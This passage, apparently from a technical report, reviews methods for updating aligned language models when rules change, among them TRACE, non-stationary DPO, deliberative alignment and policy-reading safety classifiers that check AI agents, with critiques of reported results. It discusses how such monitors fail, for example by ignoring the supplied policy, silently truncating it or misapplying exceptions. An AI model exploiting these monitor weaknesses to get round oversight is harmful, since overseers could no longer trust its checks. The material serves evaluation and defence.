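
### Continuing from the current model

A model that trains only on the changed pairs may get worse at everything else. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Their survey gives the general aim of continual learning as a low total loss over all tasks so far:

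$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $D_t$ is the data for task $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error on one example.

This aim doesn't fit a rule change without an adjustment. If each edition of a standard counts as a task, the sum asks the model to satisfy all of them at once, and the result is the same kind of compromise as training on labels from mixed editions. Chen and colleagues recognise the difficulty when they note that continual alignment has to reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything learned earlier as equally reusable. For a rule change, the objective becomes

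$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{current}}) \;+\; \lambda\, R(\theta;\, D_{\text{valid}})$$

The first term trains the model on preferences under the new edition. The second, $R$, penalises the loss of behaviour on $D_{\text{valid}}$, the old data that the new edition leaves correct. The number $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model loses that behaviour, and if it is too high, the model barely moves from the old rule.

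There are two common ways to build the retention term. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Chen and colleagues rate it the most direct remedy for forgetting, but the developer has to store the old examples, which may raise privacy problems. Regularisation instead penalises changes to the model itself, and some forms of it need no stored data. (The survey's remaining family adds new components and freezes the original weights, an approach with its own section below.)

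Replay is only safe if the developer knows which old pairs are still valid. A random sample of old pairs would bring back obsolete labels along with valid ones. With a rule register, the developer can sample only pairs whose labels are valid on the chosen day.

### The TRACE objective

TRACE sorts old pairs into those to invert, suppress or retain, and combines several of these ideas in one loss. Sen Sharma and colleagues released the first version in November 2025. *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), the project page for the ICML version, gives the revised algorithm described here.

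Training starts from the old model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that same model. The quantity $h(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability since the copy, is therefore zero for every response at the start. For a pair to invert, the loss is DPO's with the two responses exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_l) - h(y_w)]\big)$$

The subscripts keep their old meaning, so $y_l$ is the response that lost before and should now win. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this loss IPO, which is also the name of a related method that uses a squared error, so implementations should follow the formula rather than the name.

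For a pair in which both responses fail, TRACE uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

NPO pushes a response down less as the response becomes less likely. This makes it gentler than training the model to avoid a response without limit, which can ruin the model. If somebody has supplied a corrected answer, the ICML algorithm replaces the NPO loss with the DPO loss, which trains the model to prefer the corrected answer to the old winner. The old loser also breaks the rule, but the DPO loss doesn't directly push it down.

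For retained pairs, the loss is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next word, and it grows as they diverge. Sen Sharma and colleagues compute it on the retained winner. The full objective adds the parts together:

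$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{i \in I} w_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}^{(i)} + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}^{(j)} + \alpha \sum_{k \in R} \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}^{(k)}$$

$I$, $S$ and $R$ are the sets of inverted, suppressed and retained pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights $w$ decide how much each conflicting pair counts. To calculate them, TRACE first assembles a small batch of pairs that represents the new rules and computes its gradient $g_J$, which describes how the batch's loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each conflicting pair's own loss and compares the two:

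$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; g_J \cdot g_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; g_J \cdot g_k)}$$

A training step on pair $i$ moves the model in the direction $-g_i$, which changes the batch's loss by about $-\eta\, g_J \cdot g_i$ for a step of size $\eta$. A large positive product means learning this pair also helps with the rest of the new rules. If a model had only two parameters and $g_J$ were (2, 1), pairs with gradients (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) would give products of 3, 1 and −1. The pairs' weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the last pair would have no effect on training.

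In the first version, only the suppression loss was weighted, and the weights could be negative. Minimizing a negatively weighted loss increases the loss itself, so training on a pair with a negative weight would have made forbidden responses more likely. The ICML version fixes this by setting negative weights to zero.

The weighting has weaknesses that matter for certification. The batch comes from the same automatic sorting as the rest of the data, although it is supposed to be a "gold standard". About a third of it consists of suppressed pairs. For each of these, the algorithm picks a winner at random from all the compliant responses in the data, so the winner usually answers a different question.

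The batch may also miss rare clauses. The published sample command uses a batch size of 100, with 33 pairs coming from the inverted set. If 40 of 4,000 inverted pairs concern one mandatory clause, the batch will most likely contain none of them. Pairs on that clause may then get little weight, however important the clause is to an assessor. A developer could reduce this risk by including a few pairs from every changed clause in the batch.

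A low inversion loss doesn't prove that the model has switched preferences. In the earlier password example, training had raised $h$ to 5 for the eight-character answer and lowered it to −15 for the 12-character one. If the two answers were equally likely before that training, the old model favours the eight-character answer by a factor of $e^{20}$. TRACE uses this model as its new reference, so the inversion loss starts at 0.69, as if the model had no preference.

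The same sample command sets $\beta$ to 0.3. Once the update has closed half the gap, $h(y_l) - h(y_w)$ is 10 and the loss has fallen to 0.05. The model still favours the obsolete answer by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but the pair's gradient weight is only a tenth of its initial value. A developer who still has the copy of the model from before preference training can use it as the reference for inverted pairs. The loss then stays above 0.69 until the new answer becomes more likely than the obsolete one. Without that copy, the developer should compare the probabilities of the two answers directly.

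### How close TRACE comes to full retraining

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The old rules prohibited 19 categories of harm. The new rules ranked the categories by severity, allowed some content in educational or journalistic contexts, and required answers to acknowledge uncertainty.

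The other test, SynthValueBench, used 30,000 prompts from the same source. GPT-4o wrote one response that followed a set of four old rules and one that broke them. The new rules changed two of the four. The researchers checked 500 of these pairs by hand.

Annotators compared responses from models updated with TRACE, full retraining on relabelled data, and U2A, a 2025 unlearning method that weights unwanted responses and suppresses them. Without knowing which method had produced each response, they chose the one that best followed the new rules. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons and TRACE to U2A in 81.8%. On SynthValueBench, the figures were 74.6% and 85.3%.

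The first version claims that TRACE is "nearly matching" full retraining, but the win rates don't support that. Full retraining won 68.2% of its comparisons with TRACE, more than twice as many as it lost, whereas equal quality would mean 50%. The Bradley-Terry model puts all three methods on one scale by converting a win rate $p$ to a score gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. The gap is 1.50 between U2A and TRACE and 0.76 between TRACE and full retraining, so TRACE covers about two thirds of the distance from the unlearning baseline to full retraining. Sen Sharma and colleagues later wrote that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap, but that figure is its win rate over U2A. The results table on their project page also leaves out the direct comparison with full retraining.

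The human test in the first version has a more basic problem. According to its description, Sen Sharma and colleagues used TRACE to move a model trained on the new rules back to the old ones, to see whether the method could recover the original model. Yet they asked annotators which response best followed the new rules. If both statements are accurate, a model would have scored better by failing to change. Even if the description is mistaken on this point, as it may be, a test in the reverse direction is weaker evidence about a real revision, because removing a restriction isn't necessarily as easy as adding one.

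The results differ on an automatic measure, the share of responses that comply with the new rules. The table shows this share alongside scores on four general tests, all in per cent. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The general test scores come from the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment and are averages over the three models.

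| Measure | Old model | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with new rules, first version | – | 100.0 | 70.2 | 54.7 |
| Agreement with new rules, ICML version | – | 73.8 | 70.2 | 55.8 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |

The score for full retraining fell from 100% in the paper's first version to 73.8% in the ICML version, while the TRACE score stayed at 70.2%. The original 100% was presumably set by definition rather than measured. TRACE closes 34% of the gap between U2A and full retraining using the first version's figures, and 80% using the ICML figures, which Sen Sharma and colleagues list with their code.

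The newer figures are the best evidence that TRACE comes close to full retraining. But GPT-4o both sorted the training pairs and scored the final responses, so the scores wouldn't reveal a rule that it misread both times. Nearly 30% of responses still broke the new rules after TRACE, and more than a quarter did after full retraining. Both rates are too high for an assessor who expects every answer to meet a mandatory clause.

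In their ICML abstract, Sen Sharma and colleagues also claim that TRACE works "without degrading general utility". Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did stay within their margins of error, but HellaSwag fell by 3.2 points, well beyond its margin, and GPQA fell by 1.5, slightly beyond the margins. Full retraining caused no such losses. On the project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the drop in HellaSwag and consider it a good trade for better compliance. That may be true for a compliance assistant, but developers should decide case by case.

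In a further experiment, removing the retention penalty slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the new rules, from 70.7% to 71.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge unrelated to the rules, from 70.2 to 64.1. A developer who measured only compliance would have concluded that the penalty was harmful.

Removing TRACE's sorting step reduced agreement to 58.1%, and removing its weights reduced it to 62.8%, with little or no effect on MMLU. Agreement also rose with more data, from 55.9% with 5,000 pairs to 65.5% with 10,000 and 70.7% with 20,000, so a dataset with few affected pairs may give a much weaker result.

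Fully retrained models were also clearly better at resisting users who tried to talk them out of the new rules, while TRACE and U2A models were about equally vulnerable. The difference in compliance narrowed when Sen Sharma and colleagues reversed a fifth of the sorting labels, with agreement falling to about 62% for both TRACE and full retraining. Improving the labels may therefore help more than improving the training method.

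TRACE updates a finished model without returning to an earlier copy of it. It also saves computing time compared with full retraining, though it uses up some of that saving by computing a separate gradient for every conflicting pair before training begins. It didn't save any labelling in these tests, because both methods used labels made by GPT-4o and neither needed new human judgements. On this evidence, retraining is the better choice for a developer who has the earlier copy and can afford the training. TRACE is more useful to a developer who has the old pairs but only the finished model.

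### Giving older pairs less weight

Both approaches so far require somebody to work out which pairs have changed. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, avoid this by assuming that a label becomes less reliable with age. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that shrinks with time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,k_i} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})]\big), \qquad k_i = T - t_i - 1$$

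Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is the time step when pair $i$ was labelled, and $k_i$ is the pair's age, with the most recent step counting as zero. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The method needs only one thing that DPO doesn't, the date of each label.

Discounting reduces the amount of usable data. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 a month and annotators label the same number of pairs every month, the discounted data can never be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, months of fresh labels, even if the archive covers ten years. Son and colleagues analyzed the effect mathematically for a simplified class of models. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences never change. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead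 of four. In this analysis, the more preferences drift in total, the faster old data should be discounted.

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama-2-7B with simulated histories of 100 steps. In one set of tests, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ordered more than 60% of the test pairs correctly at the end, while standard methods managed about 55%. In another set, the labels shifted gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and its advantage was more than 10 points. When preferences didn't change at all, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

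Discounting also helped with sudden changes. Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs with one reward model up to a certain step and with another after it. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the pairs have new labels, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting with $\gamma$ at 0.95 raises the newer pairs' share of the total weight to about 65%.

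Discounting can therefore work for more than gradual drift. But these tests compared it only with treating every pair alike, and a developer whose standard has a known effective date can do better than that. When a rule changes on a known date, a label's age is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. If a new edition took effect last month and $\gamma$ is 0.95 a month, a label made two months ago keeps about 90% of its weight, even if the new edition has made it wrong.

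| Pair | Age | Correct under the new edition? | Weight from discounting | Weight it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause that hasn't changed | 24 months | Yes | 0.29 | 1 |
| Password length, judged under the old edition | 2 months | No | 0.90 | 0 |

Discounting gives the wrong label three times the weight of the correct one. A faster discount doesn't solve the problem, because reducing the two-month-old pair's weight to 0.05 would require a $\gamma$ of about 0.22. A valid pair only six months old would then have almost no weight.

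New labels also take time to outweigh old ones. In the first month after the change, that month's labels have a combined weight of 1 out of a total of nearly 20, so about 95% of the weight on the password clause would still support the old minimum, even if annotators applied the new rule from the first day. A model that follows a rule several months late isn't much use for certification.

One of the experiments by Son and colleagues indirectly supports using the date itself. For sudden changes between helpfulness and safety, they set the discount from the step at which the change took place. With a change at step 81, their formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.76, and a pair labelled just before the change counts for about 0.004. That is almost the same as deleting everything older than the change. If the developer knows the date and the clause, it can delete only the labels that the change made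 wrong:

$$\text{weight}_i = v_i\, \gamma^{\,k_i}$$

The factor $v_i$ is 1 if the rule register shows that the label is valid on the chosen day and 0 if it isn't. For labels based on a numbered clause, $\gamma$ should be 1, because age alone doesn't make a correct verdict wrong. For labels about tone or inclusiveness, which have no effective date, a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 is reasonable. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but it needs only the dates and rule references in the label table.

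Another idea is to put the date of each label in the prompt so the model can learn how preferences changed. Son and colleagues tried this on the opinion data and found no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO. The model received only a time step, so the result doesn't show whether including the text of the rules would help.

### Training the text of the rules into the model

Preference pairs teach a model a rule indirectly, through examples of responses the rule favours. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the rules (Guan, Joglekar et al., *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the method trains it to recall the relevant rules in those steps and apply them.

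To create the training data, the developer gives a model a user's question and the text of the relevant safety rules, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains on what remains, so that the model learns to reproduce the relevant rules from memory. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the rules supplies the reward. People write the rules but don't need to label the answers.

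Given the shop owner's question, a model trained this way might recall the standard's 12-character minimum, check whether the system can support that length, and recommend 12 characters. It can apply the rule to questions unlike any in the training data, a skill that is harder to learn from pairs that show only which answer was preferred.

A developer whose rules keep changing can't update the model just by replacing the document, because the text is now in the model's weights. After a revision, the developer has to find every training example whose reasoning relies on a changed clause, generate new examples with the new text, have the judge check them and train again. Even an example with a correct answer may need replacing. If its reasoning gives seven characters as the minimum and its answer recommends 12, the answer complies with the new edition, but the reasoning would teach the model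 the obsolete clause. Each example therefore needs a reference to the rule register, just as a preference label does.

Deliberative alignment makes frequent revisions more affordable because generating examples costs much less than collecting human preferences. It needs no new human labels and no training from scratch, but it does change the weights and repeats at least part of the alignment stage. If the developer continues from the old model to save time, the model may keep recalling the old clause, which is the reverse of the forgetting problem. The developer can easily search the model's written reasoning for quotations from the old edition, but finding none doesn't prove that the old clause had no effect, because the written steps may not include everything that influenced the answer.

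In deliberative alignment, the rules are fixed before training begins. *Governance in Motion*, a 2025 EMNLP paper, lets them change along with the model. Its method, COCOA, starts with a written constitution and uses the model's behavior under it to find faults. The principles are revised to address those faults, the model is trained to follow the new version, and the cycle repeats. The resulting constitution then guides a stage of reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters did considerably better on standard safety tests after this training, which used no human labels.

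The revisions in COCOA come from the model's own behaviour, whereas a change to PCI DSS comes from a standards body and applies whether or not the model was doing well. A developer can't let a training process rewrite the password minimum because the model gets it wrong, but could reasonably let the process improve the guidelines for applying the standard, such as when to ask which login a shop owner means. Each accepted revision creates a new edition of those guidelines. The developer should enter each edition in the rule register with its date, and a person should check that it still agrees with the standard before any model trains on it.

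## Giving the model the current rule at run time

If a model learns a rule through training, developers must retrain it each time the rule changes. A rule-reading model avoids this because it receives the rule's text with each case. An ordinary classifier with weights $\theta$ computes its verdict from the case $c$ alone, as $f_\theta(c)$, while a rule-reading model computes $f_\theta(p, c)$, where $p$ is the text of the rule. When the rule changes, the developer edits $p$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

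Suppose a classifier that reads the current rule checks an assistant's draft answers before a shop owner receives them. When the minimum password length rises from 7 to 12 characters, the developer changes the number in the clause, and the classifier should then reject any draft that recommends eight. OpenAI uses an internal tool of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can change a safety policy in production in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

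The draft will fail only if the model's verdict depends on the supplied text. A model that learned one rule in training can ignore the text and still give correct verdicts as long as the text matches that rule, so the fault shows up only when the rule changes.

### Training a model to read the rule

If every training example comes with the same rule, the rule's text carries no information, and a model can learn to give perfect verdicts without it. The data therefore has to pair the same case with several versions of the rule, so that the case alone doesn't determine the label. The password clause makes this easy:

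| Minimum in the supplied rule | Answer recommending 8 | Answer recommending 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (old edition) | Meets | Meets |
| 10 (invented) | Fails | Meets |
| 12 (new edition) | Fails | Meets |
| 16 (invented) | Fails | Fails |

The invented versions keep the model from learning that 12 is always the right number. They also take almost no extra work, because once an annotator has recorded that an answer recommends eight characters, a program can work out the verdict for any minimum. Obsolete labels become useful again too. If the label table kept the verdicts under both the old and new editions, the two form a training pair. Clauses that depend on words such as "appropriate" take more work, since somebody has to judge the case again under each version.

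Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built data like this on a larger scale for *AdaGuard*, a set of classifiers that check AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as email or a file system. The researchers started from records of agents at work, which include the user's requests, the agent's actions and the results the tools returned. For some examples they kept the record and changed the rules, by altering a permission, a threshold or an exception. For others they kept the rules and changed the record, so that the agent refused a request it had carried out before, or had authorisation it previously lacked. They also shuffled and renumbered rules and added related rules that the agent hadn't broken, to teach the classifiers that such changes don't affect compliance.

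The resulting dataset has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, each with between one and 100 rules. Variants of the same record are all in the same set, so the test set doesn't contain near-copies of the training data. The correct output for each example is a short analysis followed by a list of every rule the agent broke.

Feng and colleagues first trained on these outputs directly, then used reinforcement learning with a graded reward. A list with exactly the right rules earns 1, and an unreadable response earns −1. Apart from a small deduction for long answers, a list with missing or wrong rules earns

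$$R = -0.5 + F_{\text{set}} + 0.25\,F_{\text{seq}}$$

Here $F_{\text{set}}$ measures the overlap between the listed rules and the broken ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and $F_{\text{seq}}$ also accounts for their order. If the agent broke rules 3 and 7, listing only rule 3 scores 0.33, and listing rules 3, 7 and 9 scores 0.50. Reporting no violation scores −0.50. In this example a missed violation lowers the score more than a false alarm does, which suits certification.

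The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 89.5% of the test examples as compliant or violating and gave the complete list of broken rules in 77.1%. GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, scored 76.1% and 52.7%. Despite the reward, the AdaGuard model's errors were mostly omissions. It missed 18% of the violating cases and wrongly flagged about 3% of the compliant ones.

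The 1,000 test examples came from the same process as the training data, so DynaBench, a set of 543 cases with rules from another research group, is a better test of whether the skill transfers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% there, behind DynaGuard, an older rule-reading classifier (80.1%), and GPT-5.2 (83.1%). The smallest AdaGuard model fell from 82.6% on the original test examples to 51.4% on DynaBench, where answering "compliant" every time would score 50.8%. It had apparently learned patterns specific to one dataset. Feng and colleagues say that the DynaBench results don't establish transfer without further training, and they ran no controlled experiment to find which parts of the training produced the gains.

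*UniGuard* (2026) describes a more direct test of adding rule texts to training. The added texts raised a small classifier's score on a benchmark called PolicyGuardBench from 64.78 to 70.26, but they came from that benchmark's own training half. Gains on DynaBench and another outside test were minor. However, *LPG* (2026) presents a classifier that scored 77.85 on PolicyGuardBench without training on it. That was slightly above a version of DynaGuard, at 77.02, but below GPT-4o, a much larger general model.

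### Checking that the supplied text matters

Average accuracy can't show whether a model uses the rule it receives. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can keep a picture the same and change only the policy.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 62 pairs of images that people labelled under each of five policies. In each pair, an image-editing model had removed the offending detail from one picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The most permissive policy allowed everything, and the strictest prohibited even a picture of a kiss. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a general vision model on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After training on the most permissive policy, the model scored 100 on that policy and 0 on each of the others.

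That collapse is an extreme case, because the correct answer under the permissive policy is always "safe" and the model learned to give only that answer. Training on the strictest policy did much less harm. The score on that policy rose from 70.3 to 84.4, the score on the permissive policy fell from 47.5 to 40.7, and scores on the other three policies changed by less than four points. But the experiment still shows that putting a policy in the prompt does not help if the training examples never require the model to use it.

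Piao and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called SafeGuard-VL. In the full version, the model first learns to describe harmful details in about 100,000 images, without classifying any of them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct verdicts on images shown with policy texts. This raised the score on a benchmark with one fixed policy from 41.7 to 72.2. On the five-policy test, however, the best variant they list scored 49.43 overall, compared with 48.68 for the untrained model. The gain is also about a point if the five scores are simply averaged (50.4 compared with 49.3). A variant trained without the edited images scored 45.59, below the untrained model.

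In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more precisely. Their test has 2,000 questions about 265 images. For each image, they paired policies that call for different verdicts, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both verdicts right. A model that ignored the policy would give the same answer twice and score 0, while random guessing would score about 25. A SafeGuard-VL variant scored 4.0, although its accuracy on single questions was 53%. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5.

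Song and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1. They built its training data by separating facts from rules. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to the facts. Adding a policy requires new code but no new annotation as long as the recorded facts cover everything the policy mentions. A developer could record facts about answers in the same way, including the password length each one recommends.

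Training started with 3,000 examples in which the order and names of the policies varied at random. Another 3,816 examples showed the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. For these, Song and colleagues added a loss that compares the two directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{block}) - s(\text{allow})\,]\big)$$

Here $s(\text{block})$ and $s(\text{allow})$ are the model's scores for the verdict "unsafe" under the blocking and allowing policies. The loss is zero only when $s(\text{block})$ exceeds $s(\text{allow})$ by at least the margin $m$. If the model ignores the policy, the two scores are equal and the loss is $m$.

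Without this loss, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms.) The model had scored 72.9 before the second stage, so the extra examples alone made it worse. For a developer with labels from two editions, this suggests training on the matching verdicts together instead of mixing them into the data at random.

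The model got both sides right in 70.4% of pairs on 12 policies it hadn't trained on, nearly as often as on familiar ones (73.8%). But its accuracy on single questions dropped from 86.3% to 69.9%, behind Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, at 78.3%. People scored 90%. A developer who wants to rely on new editions without further training should compare a specialised classifier with a good general model.

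### Several rules and their exceptions

Several clauses of a standard usually apply together. In October 2025 OpenAI published the first substantial results from testing gpt-oss-safeguard, its two openly available rule-reading classifiers, on several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a case as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy supplied.

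| Model | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

Training to apply supplied policies raised the larger model's score by about 14 points, putting it slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. The measure is strict because the model must judge every policy in a case correctly. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Yet an assessor who checks every mandatory clause uses much the same standard.

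An outside test gave worse results when the rules depended on each other. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and three rule sets for each. Other models checked the work, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the verdicts. In the easiest rule sets, each rule stands alone. The next level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest level states such rules in the terms of an invented framework, to keep models from relying on what they learned in training.

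The table shows how often two models found exactly the right set of broken rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

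When rules had exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard was almost useless if it received the whole rule set at once, but it found the right set of rules in 42.3% of cases when it judged one rule at a time. Part of that gain comes from the test supplying each rule with its relevant context already assembled. A rule register can supply the same context if each clause's row includes its exclusions and links to related clauses. The invented frameworks are a harder test than most revisions, since a new edition of a standard such as PCI DSS keeps nearly all of the old vocabulary. They are closer to a regulator introducing a new scheme.

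Zhang and colleagues also found that, with separate rules, models often matched keywords and overlooked who had said something or whether the chatbot had denied it. With exceptions, a common mistake was to apply one because of a single phrase, even though other parts of the conversation ruled it out. A model could easily make this mistake with the password clause. If a shop owner mentions "our old till system", the model may apply the exception for systems that can't support 12 characters, even though the owner also says that the system accepts 20.

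Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort improved its score on a more lenient matching measure by 5.5 points on rule sets with exceptions and 14.5 on the invented frameworks, but made little difference on separate rules. Song and colleagues' image classifier, however, did better when it gave a verdict immediately than when it reasoned first. A plausible explanation is that reasoning mainly helps models work out how rules interact.

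However, the model's reasoning is weak evidence that it applied the right text. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A log of the exact clause text and the verdict is therefore more useful to an assessor than the model's explanation, although only tests can show that the verdicts are right. Assessors can also use the log to spot accidental changes. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered some judges' verdicts, so editors should treat even a grammar fix to a clause as a new version.

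### Finding the right clause in the right edition

Somebody or something has to select the relevant rule before a model can apply it. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do both when judging an AI agent's work. Its library has 30 policies, each covering one kind of operation, with 358 clauses in total. The classifier receives the record of the agent's work and a list of policy titles with short descriptions. It requests the full text of up to five policies, then explains its judgement and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe.

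A language model wrote the training set of more than 20,000 records, and each record comes with the policy that applies to it. Jiang and colleagues first trained their model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, policy and verdict. They shuffled the list of policies, changed the identifiers and added irrelevant and fake policies so that the model couldn't succeed by remembering positions or names.

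Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which the model fetched the right policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Some of the improvement may come from fetching more policies, since the average number fetched rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and the reward counts a selection as correct if the right policy is anywhere among them. When the list grew from 10 policies to 50, the success rate fell from about 99.4% to 97.1%. If an answer depended on three clauses, and the model found each independently 97.1% of the time, it would find all three about 92% of the time.

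RePolicy averaged an F1 of 88.15 across six safety benchmarks, compared with 58.47 for the model it started from and 84.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version trained without the selection step scored 85.83, so choosing a policy accounts for a little over two points. The benchmarks give each record a single safety label regardless of policy, so the scores show that the model recognises unsafe behaviour well, but not whether its verdict changes when a policy does. The largest benchmark contains only unsafe records, so it can't measure false alarms.

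Jiang and colleagues say their experiments don't cover missing, overlapping or outdated policies. Outdated text is the main danger for someone maintaining a standard. Two editions of a password clause have almost the same title and description, so a search by meaning can't reliably pick the right one. Both clauses are relevant, so better training on relevance won't solve this, and the system has to use the register to determine which edition applies.

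An assistant that answers questions about a standard should therefore retrieve clauses in a fixed sequence of steps. A program first establishes the date the question concerns and, during a transition, which edition the business uses. It asks the user if the conversation doesn't make this clear. It then runs a slightly modified version of the bitemporal query for labels, which returns only the clauses in force on that date, and searches those for relevant clauses. Finally, it adds the exclusions, definitions and notes linked to each clause it found and passes everything to the assistant. If the program finds nothing, the assistant should say so, because an answer from memory may rest on an old edition.

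The assistant needs a clause's notes as well as its text. Suppose the shop owner asks on 1 February 2025 what the standard requires. The current text of Requirement 8.3.6 sets a minimum of 12 characters, but an attached note keeps the minimum at seven until the end of March. Search systems commonly split documents into short passages. If the split separates the requirement from its note, the assistant has the right clause from the right edition but still tells the owner that 12 characters are already mandatory.

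The program should log the register row numbers with every answer. If someone later finds a mistake in a row, they can search the log for the answers that relied on that row.

### Space, speed and cost

Supplying the whole standard every time avoids the search, but it works only if the text fits within the model's input limit, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Feng and colleagues tested two versions of Laya, a small decision model whose software accepts 512 or 1,024 tokens and cuts off the rest. The software cut text from all 1,000 examples in the AdaptiveSafety test set, which AdaGuard's researchers built. The two versions scored 54.4% and 52.3%. Half the cases are compliant, so guessing would score 50%. Feng and colleagues caution that these scores reflect the software's settings, not what the models could do with the full text.

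The software still returned a verdict for every case, so a developer checking only for errors would have found none. The program that calls a rule-reading model should count the tokens first and withhold the verdict if any part of a clause would be cut off.

When all the rules fit in the prompt, their number may matter less than the connections between them. AdaGuard's largest model was right in 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules, about the same as its overall score, although the shorter rule sets were tested on different cases. The *SafePyramid* rule sets that gpt-oss-safeguard failed on had only 29 rules on average, but many of those rules modified others. This again favours selecting the relevant clauses of a long standard and supplying each with its exceptions.

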